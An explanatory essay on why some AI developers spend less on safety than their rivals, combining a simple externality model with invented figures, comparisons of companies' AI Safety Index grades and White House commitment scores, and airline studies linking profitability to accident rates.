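# Why some AI developers underinvest in safety relative to their rivals

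## What it means to underinvest in safety

General-purpose AI systems are programs that can write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out tasks in many fields. The companies that build the most capable ones include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. Their products share many hazards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups these into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (from simple errors to a loss of human control) and systemic risks such as disruption of labour markets.

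Developers facing these hazards differ widely in how much they test before a release, how many people they assign to safety, who inside the firm can stop a launch and how much they tell outsiders. Most of these practices remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them by law. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks also vary in the risks they cover and the actions they prescribe.

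Observers have variously attributed the gaps to shortage of money, position in the race to build stronger systems, ownership, exposure to lawsuits, regulation, and pressure from other AI firms. The AI industry's record is too short to test most of these explanations, so much of the evidence comes from airlines, nuclear power, oil, chemicals and nursing homes.

### Behind one's rivals, or below what society would want

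Safety investment means the money, staff, computing power and delay that a firm accepts to make harm from its product less likely or less severe. Delay counts because a finished model earns nothing while it is being tested. Computing power is scarce, and Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes safety research as competing for chips with capability research (work to make models stronger) and service to paying customers. A chip used for safety work neither earns revenue nor advances the next model. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on keeping superintelligent systems under control. Outsiders struggle to check figures like this because safety research can look much like capability research and sometimes advances it.

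A developer underinvests in safety relative to its rivals when it invests less than other firms that face a comparable hazard. A leader is a firm whose safety practice is well above that of its rivals, and a laggard is one whose practice is well below. Both terms refer only to safety, not to race position, which is how far a developer is ahead of or behind its rivals in capability. A firm could easily rank first in safety and last in capability, or the reverse.

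Investing less than society would want is a different failing, and every firm in an industry may share it. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates the best level of spending for society. His baseline case assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years, half of which spending could remove, and gives no weight to future generations. The best level in that case is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Most other scenarios justify at least 1 percent, and the exceptions combine a low risk with spending that achieves little. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) put actual spending on AI safety research at close to zero percent of world output. They calculate that even at the low end of expert estimates of the risk, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to remove it completely, though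 nobody knows how to do that. All these percentages depend on guesses about the size of the risk and how much spending can reduce it. Still, actual spending is far enough below 1 percent that the guesses could be well off and it would still be too low.

A firm can lead its rivals and still invest too little in safety. Suppose society would want each of two developers to spend $150 million on the safety of a new model, but developer A spends $69 million and developer B spends $35 million. A spends about twice as much as B, but less than half of what it should. Real grades show a similar pattern. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the top grade for existential safety was a D in the summer 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute's recurring grading of AI developers by a panel of outside experts.

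### Harm that falls on other people

The standard economic reason to expect a whole industry to invest too little in safety is that firms do not pay for some of the harm they cause to people other than their customers. Economists call this harm an externality. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that lets someone create intimate images of a person without that person's consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm, which the developer does not take into account unless a court or regulator intervenes.

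The motive to prevent harm weakens further, they argue, when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Harm spread over millions of people gives no single victim much reason to sue. Harm that arrives in ten years counts for little against this year's revenue, and the managers who made the decision may have left by then. And if nobody can connect the harm to a particular model or design choice, nobody can make the developer pay for it. Harm from AI is unusually hard to trace because the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed the application and the user may all have contributed.

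Some harms may also be too large for anyone to pay for. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole insurance industry (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Victims would bear any loss beyond what the firm and its insurers could pay, which is the problem of the judgment-proof firm on a very large scale. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti 2026) objects that the filing has little about the risks to everybody else. This is unsurprising, because a prospectus exists to inform investors about losses that could fall on them, whereas the externality consists of losses that fall on other people.

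Even when an AI system harms a developer's own customers, the developer may bear only part of the loss. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to its AI system to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot gives travellers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. The agencies' reputations suffer, while the provider gains from a safer system only through the higher fees it can then charge. Under subscription pricing, the provider's share of the joint gain equals its bargaining power, so it may invest less than the agencies would collectively have been willing to fund. Competition among the agencies has the opposite effect in this model. Each tries to outdo the others, and they generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The analysis covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophes,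 but it gives reason to doubt that competition always erodes safety.

### An illustrative model

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how an externality combines with other pressures. Its results are not estimates for any real company.

If a firm spends x million dollars on safety, the probability of a serious accident is p0·exp(−kx). This probability is p0 if the firm spends nothing, and it falls by a constant proportion with each additional million, at a rate set by k. An accident does harm L, of which the firm bears a share s. Each dollar of safety spending costs the firm 1 + d dollars, where d is the added burden of scarce funds or lost time. A firm has a high d if it must borrow on bad terms or if it loses sales to a rival while its model waits for tests.

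The firm's total expected cost is then

(1 + d)·x + s·L·p0·exp(−kx)

One more dollar of safety spending adds 1 + d to the first term and takes k·s·L·p0·exp(−kx) off the second. The firm goes on spending until these two amounts are equal. Solving for x gives its best level of spending:

x* = (1/k) · ln( k·p0·s·L / (1 + d) )

If the fraction inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the firm spends nothing at all.

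Now let p0 = 0.1, k = 0.02 and L = 10,000. An accident does 10 billion dollars of harm and has a one in ten chance of happening if the firm takes no precautions. Each 35 million dollars of safety spending roughly halves that chance.

| Share of harm the firm bears (s) | Extra cost per safety dollar (d) | Safety spending ($ million) | Remaining accident probability | Expected harm to everyone ($ million) |
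|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 150 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 69 | 2.5% | 250 |
| 1 | 1 | 115 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 35 | 5% | 500 |

A firm that pays for all the harm and has no shortage of money or time spends $150 million on safety, the amount society would want. If it bears only a fifth of the harm, its spending falls by more than half and the remaining risk is five times as high. A shortage that doubles the cost of each safety dollar also doubles the remaining risk. The effects multiply, so a firm subject to both has ten times the risk. Compared with the first firm, it saves $115 million and adds $450 million in expected harm. In the earlier example, developers A and B both bear a fifth of the harm, and B's safety dollars also cost it double.

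Some of the cost of delay, d, may be a real loss to society, for instance when patients wait longer for a useful medical tool. To that extent, society would also choose less than 150 million.

The figures in the example fit a well-known result from information security. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates Gordon and Loeb's 2002 finding that, under broad assumptions, the best level of protective spending never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss. Without precautions, the expected loss in the example is 1,000 million dollars, and the firm that bears all of it spends 15 percent of that. The firm that bears a fifth expects to lose 200 million and spends about 35 percent of it, so it looks more diligent relative to its own exposure even though it leaves most of the harm to others.

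### Sorting the proposed causes

A court raises s directly when it makes a firm compensate victims, and a firm's owners can raise it from the inside. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, as its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains. A board that took this duty seriously would act as if s were higher, whether or not anyone could sue. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-seeking firms that can each slow down or race. They find that the firms can more easily sustain a safe pace without a government to impose it if they count any of society's losses as their own.

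A firm's finances and its position in the race affect d. A firm short of cash gives up something more valuable for each dollar it spends on safety, and a firm in a close race gives up more for each month of delay. The size of that loss from delay depends on what its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a statement that Anthropic will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does.

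The relative size of s and d is an open question. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) attempts an estimate by modeling three developers who compete for a commercial prize. A catastrophe would destroy the stakes of all three, but each gains from arriving early and bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. When they race, they pass through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule. If one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. The contest for the prize, which resembles d, accounts for 65 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 44 percent if it carries a 25 percent chance. The danger that each developer's speed adds for the others accounts for the rest. Gan took these probabilities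 from a scenario, and the developers' calculations leave out harm to the public, so the split is better evidence that rivalry matters than of exactly how much it matters.

Regulation sets a minimum x. A minimum of 50 million dollars would raise developer B from 35 million to 50 million and leave developer A at 69 million. The gap between them would shrink from 34 million to 19 million, but both would still be far below 150 million. A minimum can substantially reduce relative underinvestment, but it does little to reduce the social shortfall unless the regulator sets it high. In Tsoy's model, minimum standards never reduce safety investment, but overly strict ones can drive the provider out of the market. The model assumes perfect enforcement, which no real regulator can achieve.

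Peers can change any of these terms. An industry body might hold members responsible for one another's accidents, which would raise s, or have them all delay together, which would lower d. It might also set its own minimum.

### Mistaken beliefs and other omissions

The formula holds only if the firm knows p0. If the true figure is 10 percent but the firm believes it is 2 percent, it will spend 69 million dollars on safety even if it expects to pay for all the harm it causes. A well-informed firm that expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm would spend the same amount. Beliefs about AI risk do differ this much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan, while Growiec and Prettner use 1 percent to represent the low estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Heavier liability would make the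 mistaken firm spend more, but still less than a well-informed firm under the same law. Gan cites earlier work that reached a similar conclusion about taxes, which fall short when developers disagree about the risk.

The model has other gaps. It assumes that enough spending can remove nearly all the risk, whereas in Jones's baseline half the risk remains however much is spent. It gives every firm the same k, although a skilled safety team reduces risk more per dollar and may publish findings that rivals can use for free. It also leaves out that some safety work pays for itself because customers want reliable products, and that some founders and employees care about the harm regardless of who bears it. Finally, it treats L as a sum of money, which makes little sense for human extinction.

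Different causes can produce the same safety budget, so comparing budgets cannot identify the cause. Researchers instead look for an event that changed one cause for some firms and not for others. They often use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in the affected firms with the change in similar, unaffected firms. If yearly accidents fall from 10 to 6 in a state that passes a liability law, and from 10 to 9 in neighbouring states that do not, researchers would attribute three of the four avoided accidents to the law. This is valid only if accidents in both places would have followed the same trend without the law.

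## How far apart AI developers are, and how well this is measured

AI companies rarely reveal what they spend on safety, so outsiders compare them mainly by what they publish about their tests, policies and governance. The main current comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, was still the latest in early December.

### Grades from the AI Safety Index

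The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, which are practices such as letting outsiders test a model before release. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, news reports, outside benchmarks and a survey that five companies returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. A company's score in a domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores. An A is worth 4.0 points, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, and a plus or minus changes the grade by 0.3.

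| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Returned survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
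| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are Chinese developers. Anthropic leads Mistral by 2.33 points, or more than two letter grades. By letter grade, the gap is widest in governance, which covers a company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers. It is narrowest in existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The best grade there is a D+, so the leaders are not far ahead of anyone. These letter-grade gaps are approximate because an F covers every score below about 0.7.

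Risk assessment is one example of the differences behind the grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all published tests of whether their flagship models could help someone make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. xAI published a few benchmark results on biology and cyberattacks but nothing on AI research. Z.ai reported one cybersecurity score, which it did not present as a risk assessment. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral reported no tests for any of these risks.

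The leading developers also have gaps in their safety testing. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company ran a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm, though Anthropic had run such trials on an earlier model. None of the nine companies reported hiring outside experts to check the quality of its safety tests.

### How 16 companies kept their promises to the White House

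Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report publicly on their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) scored how well the companies had kept these commitments. It divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point only if a company's own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator required.

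Two members of the team independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76 percent), and the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time, so even yes-or-no questions about public documents require a good deal of judgement.

The scores ranged from 83.3 percent for OpenAI to 13.3 percent for Apple, with an average of 53 percent. Anthropic scored 80.0 percent, Google 76.7, Microsoft 73.3, and Amazon and Meta 66.7 each. These five companies and OpenAI were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI. The six members averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for the eight that signed that September.

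These two patterns largely overlap, because all six Forum members were among the seven companies that signed first. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 36.7 percent, below the September average. Knowing that a company signed early therefore adds little to knowing whether it belonged to the Forum, although a single company is thin evidence.

Forum members also had a small built-in advantage. Wang and colleagues gave seven companies a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, largely because of their Forum membership. That point is worth 3.3 percentage points, about a tenth of the difference between members and non-members. The rest of the difference could have arisen because membership makes companies more careful, because careful companies join, or because large AI developers have more staff to write safety documents. The study cannot separate these explanations.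 Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better.

Some of the points are a poor measure of effort. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, in many cases because they do not make models that produce either. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. The average score on this commitment was 17 percent. Some of those 11 hardly develop models of their own, and others may have good reasons to keep their security measures secret.

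The two comparisons have only four companies in common. Both rank Anthropic, OpenAI and Google above Meta, but they disagree about whether Anthropic or OpenAI comes first. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because both depend heavily on what companies publish. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not sign the White House commitments, so the study can't be used to check their failing grades in the index.

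### Staff, computing power and time

Neither comparison measures safety investment directly, because none of their indicators covers how many people work on safety or what share of computing power they receive. The Future of Life Institute did ask developers in its survey how many full-time technical staff work mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and it described that team's work as immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their safety teams but did not give their sizes.

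| Company | Technical safety staff | Longest continuous access for an outside tester | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Teams named, no number | Not disclosed | 46 |
| OpenAI | Teams named, no number | 2 to 3 weeks | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | Not disclosed | 2 to 3 weeks | 40 |
| Meta | Teams named, no number | Not disclosed | 9 |
| Z.ai | "10+" | No outside testing | 0 |
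| Alibaba Cloud | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 4 |
| xAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |
| DeepSeek | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |
| Mistral | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

One answer out of nine is not enough to compare headcounts, and second-hand estimates can't replace the missing answers because nobody can check them against company records. The evidence on computing power is also insufficient, since OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent does not show how much its safety researchers received.

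Testing time is the closest thing to a direct measure of the delay a company accepts. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they gave any outside tester was more than two weeks but no more than three. This is an upper limit on one kind of testing, and it does not show how long the release was delayed. OpenAI's outside tests finished only after many of its own staff had begun using the model, whereas Meta's finished before its staff had broad access. Meta was therefore more careful than OpenAI about the timing of tests, although its overall score was lower (1.32 against 2.28).

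Access also affects how much a tester can find in a given time. OpenAI and Meta let some testers use a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind switched off the relevant safety filters but did not report giving testers a version without that training. All three limited how many queries a tester could send. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, pre-release versions of its model but did not say how long the institute had them.

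The count of safety papers measures output, not spending. It includes only work that could help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or loss of control, not papers on making models more capable. The top three companies produced 114 of the 127 papers. The count would miss any safety research a company kept private, and it gives a short paper the same weight as a project that took a large team a year. Still, counting problems alone can't easily explain a difference of 46 papers to zero.

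Companies publish some figures for their spending on outside research. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to an international fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, and Google DeepMind distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year. The OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit arm, has promised at least $1 billion within 12 months as part of a commitment that also covers health research. Anthropic runs a paid fellowship programme and usually gives approved outside researchers $1,000 in credits to use its models. None of these figures includes internal spending on safety, which probably makes up most of the total.

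### How much of the gap is silence

The four lowest-ranked companies, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not return the survey. Careless companies may be less willing to respond, or not responding may make a company look more careless than it is. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, and it has to assume that what companies officially report is true.

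Answering the institute's survey does not guarantee a much better grade. Z.ai, which otherwise discloses fairly little, answered it and scored 0.88 overall, while Alibaba Cloud did not answer and scored 0.87. The institute found no public plan for monitoring how Z.ai's staff use its models, but the company said in the survey that it logs this use and analyses it for suspicious activity. It also reported a written policy of notifying a regulator if a model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, which OpenAI said it did not have. However, Z.ai confirmed that it had commissioned no outside testing and had no published safety framework.

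The current harms domain offers a better test, because it depends least on what companies choose to publish. It covers several outside safety benchmarks, reported incidents, privacy, watermarking and military use. In this domain Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both received a C-, well above Meta's D-. They trailed Anthropic by about one point, compared with almost 1.8 points overall. Publishing little could therefore explain a fair part of their low overall grades.

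Among the bottom three companies, DeepSeek received a D- for current harms and xAI and Mistral each received an F, leaving all three about as far behind Anthropic as they were overall. This domain is an imperfect measure, since benchmarks mostly test ordinary model behaviour and a company with more users will tend to have more incidents. But if these companies were doing a great deal of safety work in private, we would expect at least some of it to show up in how their products behave.

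Undisclosed safety work would have to raise Mistral's grades by about two full letters in each of five domains to bring its overall score up to Google DeepMind's 2.01. This rough calculation assumes that Mistral's grade in the sixth domain, current harms, is right. On the same assumption, DeepSeek would need about 1.8 grades more in each of the five domains, xAI 1.6 and Alibaba Cloud 1.4.

Hidden work on that scale seems unlikely, partly because some of the evidence against these companies goes beyond a lack of published safety work. Mistral signed international commitments that call for safety frameworks but has not published one. xAI pays outsiders who find security flaws in its systems, but its rules explicitly exclude problems with model behaviour and AI safety.

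A smaller correction could still change the order of the lower-ranked companies. One extra letter grade in each of the five domains would lift Alibaba Cloud to 1.70 and xAI to 1.48, both above Meta's 1.32. The lead of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind over the other six companies is therefore much more secure than the order among those six.

Low disclosure may also mean something different in China. Chinese developers must register their algorithms with the authorities and assess the security of their services before launch. The Future of Life Institute suggests that these requirements may be one reason they publish fewer voluntary policies. It gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each domain and let them decide how much allowance to make.

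Disclosure can also make a company look better than it is. Meta's written whistleblowing policy looked reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced an agreement that stopped a critic from disparaging it. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud had records that did not match their policies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development. A safety framework is good evidence of what a company was willing to promise on a given date, but weaker evidence of whether it will keep the promise when doing so is against its interests.

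### Who does the grading, and by what standard

The Future of Life Institute campaigns as well as publishing grades. Its other recent projects include the Pro-Human AI Declaration and a campaign named Protect What's Human. Two of the 37 indicators reflect its own activities or outlook fairly directly. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Outside experts do the scoring, but the institute chooses both the experts and the indicators. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation.

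A publisher worried about AI might well pick strict graders, who would lower every company's marks but would not by themselves put Anthropic two grades above Mistral. Existential safety is the domain closest to the institute's central concern, and the companies differ least on it. Without it, the gap between Anthropic and Mistral would grow from 2.33 points to about 2.5 or more. Leaving out information sharing, the domain most explicitly about disclosure, would shrink the gap only slightly, to between 2.2 and 2.3.

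The choice of indicators is a bigger problem for measuring the gap. The Future of Life Institute says it focused on practices where it could identify meaningful differences between companies. This makes sense for a ranking, but it probably exaggerates the gap because it excludes practices on which companies are alike. The index also leaves out practices that outsiders can't easily assess. The institute's examples are investment in securing model weights, which companies rarely disclose, and safety culture, which is hard to measure. Either could affect the risk of a serious accident more than several of the indicators in the index.

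Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts within a domain. The institute admits that this makes the grades less consistent and that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. On whistleblowing, for example, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. Individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

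If one of five reviewers grading a domain changes their grade for a company by a full letter, the company's overall score moves by about 0.03. That is more than the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud or the 0.02 by which OpenAI missed a C+, but far less than the 0.69 gap between Google DeepMind and Meta.

Comparisons over time need similar care. xAI's score fell from 1.17 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 0.65 in the next edition. The fall may be partly due to changes in measurement, because the institute added two indicators, on major incidents and military use, and xAI stopped returning the survey.

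Even an accurate index of safety practice would be an imperfect measure of relative underinvestment, because the reviewers apply the same absolute standards to every company, whatever its size and however powerful its models. A developer with a weaker model has fewer dangerous abilities to test for, so the same grade may reflect a smaller failing. DeepSeek, for example, did not have a model among the ten most capable when the Future of Life Institute selected companies in April 2026. A small company could also devote a larger share of its budget to safety than Google does and still publish fewer papers and run fewer tests. Outsiders cannot tell whether any company does this without seeing the companies' budgets.

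## Whether firms short of money are less safe

A shortage of money is perhaps the most obvious reason for a firm to spend less on safety than its rivals. In the model above, it raises d, the extra cost of each safety dollar. But a firm short of money could cut many things, and the shortage alone doesn't explain why safety would be among the first. Economists who study airlines have explained this in some detail, and they can test their explanation against decades of accident records.

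### Why a firm short of cash might cut safety first

An airline that spends less on pilot training and maintenance saves money every month, whereas crashes are rare and come at random. Savage points out in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that even a very careless airline may go several years without a visibly worse safety record.

Passengers can't see maintenance cuts either, so they keep paying the normal fare. They would notice at once if the airline dropped flights or meals. Even the airline's staff struggle to say how much risk a particular cut adds, so the head of maintenance finds it hard to refuse one.

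An airline bears only a small part of the cost of a crash. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) cites an estimate that a crash lowers the airline's market value by about 1 percent, or $4.5 million on average. According to Savage, the same research found that the airline temporarily loses bookings worth 10 to 15 percent of one month's demand.

All this tempts rich airlines as well as poor ones. A shortage of cash adds urgency, because a firm that may not survive the year has little use for a benefit that arrives in three years. Its managers may hope that saving on safety will keep it alive until business improves, or they may expect bankruptcy to shield it from victims' claims. Savage also lists motives that don't depend on financial distress, such as lifting the share price or attracting a buyer.

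### Accidents and profits at 35 US airlines

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested the argument on 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She had no adequate data on safety spending, so she counted accidents, defined as events involving death, serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. The average airline had 1.3 accidents a year, few of them fatal.

She measured financial health by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses but before interest and tax. She used the previous year's margin because accidents themselves cost money, so an airline's low margin in the year of a crash could be a result of the crash rather than a cause.

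Rose used a Poisson model, a standard tool for counting rare events:

expected accidents = departures × exp(a + b·M + other factors)

Here M is the airline's margin in the previous year, and b measures how strongly accidents rise or fall with it. The other factors are the calendar year, the average length of flights, the airline's accumulated experience, its share of international flights and whether it was Alaskan. The calendar year matters because flying became much safer for everyone over the period.

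She estimated b at −0.969. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, which is one standard deviation, goes with about 7.4 percent fewer accidents (0.076 × 0.969 ≈ 0.074). At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. An airline with 300,000 departures a year would have about one fewer accident every 13 years.

The estimated effect of airlines' margins on their accident rates is modest and imprecise. If margins made no difference, chance would produce an estimate this far from zero about 7% of the time. Other conditions mattered far more. Alaskan airlines, for example, had roughly three and a half times the accident rate of comparable airlines elsewhere.

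The effect also depended on the airline's size. The table shows the change associated with a one-percentage-point increase in margin when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. Incidents are hazards that did not end in an accident, and Rose had incident data for 26 of the airlines.

| Average departures a year | Airlines in full sample | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
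|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | 15 | −2.8% | −4.2% |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | 14 | −1.8% | −2.7% |
| Over 225,000 | 6 | −0.7% (not distinguishable from zero) | +0.7% |

There were too few accidents to prove that the three groups differ, but the incident data show it clearly. However, airlines report some incidents themselves, and a careful airline may report more. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may have found it easier to raise money, or that the regulator may have watched them more closely and left them less room to cut back on safety.

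In Rose's data, the link between profit and accidents became larger and more precise when each airline's good years were compared with its own bad years. This comparison helps rule out the possibility that good managers might produce both profit and safety. Suppose airline A is well run, earns 10 percent every year and has two accidents per million departures, while badly run airline B earns 2 percent and has four. Profit would seem to bring safety even if extra money would change nothing at either airline. Comparing each airline only with itself removes any lasting difference between them, including the quality of their managers. If management were the whole explanation, the link should then disappear.

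A change of management could still hurt profits one year and safety the next. Stamolampros offers some evidence against this explanation by looking at pressures that airline managers don't control. Across the US industry, accidents and incidents rose with fuel prices and interest rates. Stamolampros attributes this more to managers' decisions than to stress among staff, using safety violations as a rough measure of the decisions and employees' online reviews as a rough measure of the stress.

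Later studies partly confirm Rose's result. *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005) also found fewer accidents at more profitable US airlines. Savage reports that its data covered 12 major and 18 regional airlines from 1980 to 2002, and that there was again no clear effect among the majors alone.

Savage also describes a study of 120 Canadian airlines from 1976 to 1987. Among the small airlines, the more profitable ones had more accidents, those that spent more on maintenance had fewer, and those with large debts and negative equity had worse safety. A possible explanation is that an airline can raise its margin by skimping on maintenance. If so, a high margin may be a sign of low safety spending, and debt may be a better sign that a firm is short of money.

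### When profits are close to target

A study by Peter Madsen, a professor at Brigham Young University (BYU), is harder to reconcile with Rose's. It covered 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, which had 915 accidents. Accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target, and less likely when profits were far above or below it. BYU reports that each 10 percent deviation from the target, in either direction, was associated with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 incidents.

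He attributes this to people taking risks to reach a goal, often without realising it. A manager who is just short of the target can close the gap by postponing some maintenance. Postponing maintenance won't close a large gap, and a manager who is far ahead of the target has no need to do it.

Above the target, more profit goes with fewer accidents in both studies, but below it their results conflict. An airline that goes from a healthy margin to heavy losses becomes more dangerous according to Rose's equation and safer according to Madsen's. Rose's result gives regulators a reason to inspect small airlines in financial trouble, whereas Madsen's gives them a reason to inspect airlines that are about to meet their targets.

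Part of the conflict may come from the equations used. Rose's equation only allows accidents to rise or fall steadily with profit, so it could not have detected a peak in the middle. If accidents peak near the profit target, a study that fits a steady trend will find that accidents fall as profit rises when most of its airlines are above target, and that they rise with profit when most are below. This could explain why earlier studies disagreed, as Madsen argues.

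Rose and Madsen also measure somewhat different things, since an airline with a very thin margin may still be doing better than it has recently. The difference matters less for Rose's strongest results, which come from comparing each airline with its own long-run average. That is fairly similar to Madsen's comparison with the recent past.

Some independent evidence suggests that firms in trouble can become more careful. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* describes a study of what airlines around the world did after an accident that destroyed an aircraft. Among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased their sales of aircraft by 55 percent and those with high profits by 29 percent. The researchers' explanation is that another accident could put a weak airline out of business, while a prosperous one could survive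 the scandal.

However, replacing aircraft is a visible decision that senior managers take after a disaster, while Rose's argument is about quiet cuts before one. A struggling airline might do both, and the researchers suggest that senior managers may replace aircraft partly to make up for cost-cutting elsewhere in the firm.

On balance, the evidence suggests that small and medium-sized firms tend to become somewhat less safe when their profits fall from good to mediocre. It is still unclear how serious financial trouble affects a firm's safety.

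### Profits and losses at AI developers

OpenAI came second in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, well ahead of Meta, even though OpenAI was making heavy losses and Meta's advertising business makes very large profits. OpenAI's margin was −150 percent in the second quarter of 2026, when the institute was finishing its evidence for the index. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter.

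Rose's airlines typically made or lost a few percent of revenue, so OpenAI's third-quarter margin of −109 percent lies far outside her data. Taken literally, her equation would predict an accident rate at that margin nearly three times that of a firm that broke even, but this result mainly reflects how far the equation is being extrapolated.

Rose could treat a low margin as a rough sign that an airline was short of cash, but losses are a less reliable sign of this at an AI developer. OpenAI's investors have knowingly financed spending far above its revenue in the hope of later profits. The value of d depends on how hard it is to find another dollar, and a company can lose billions while investors still compete to fund it.

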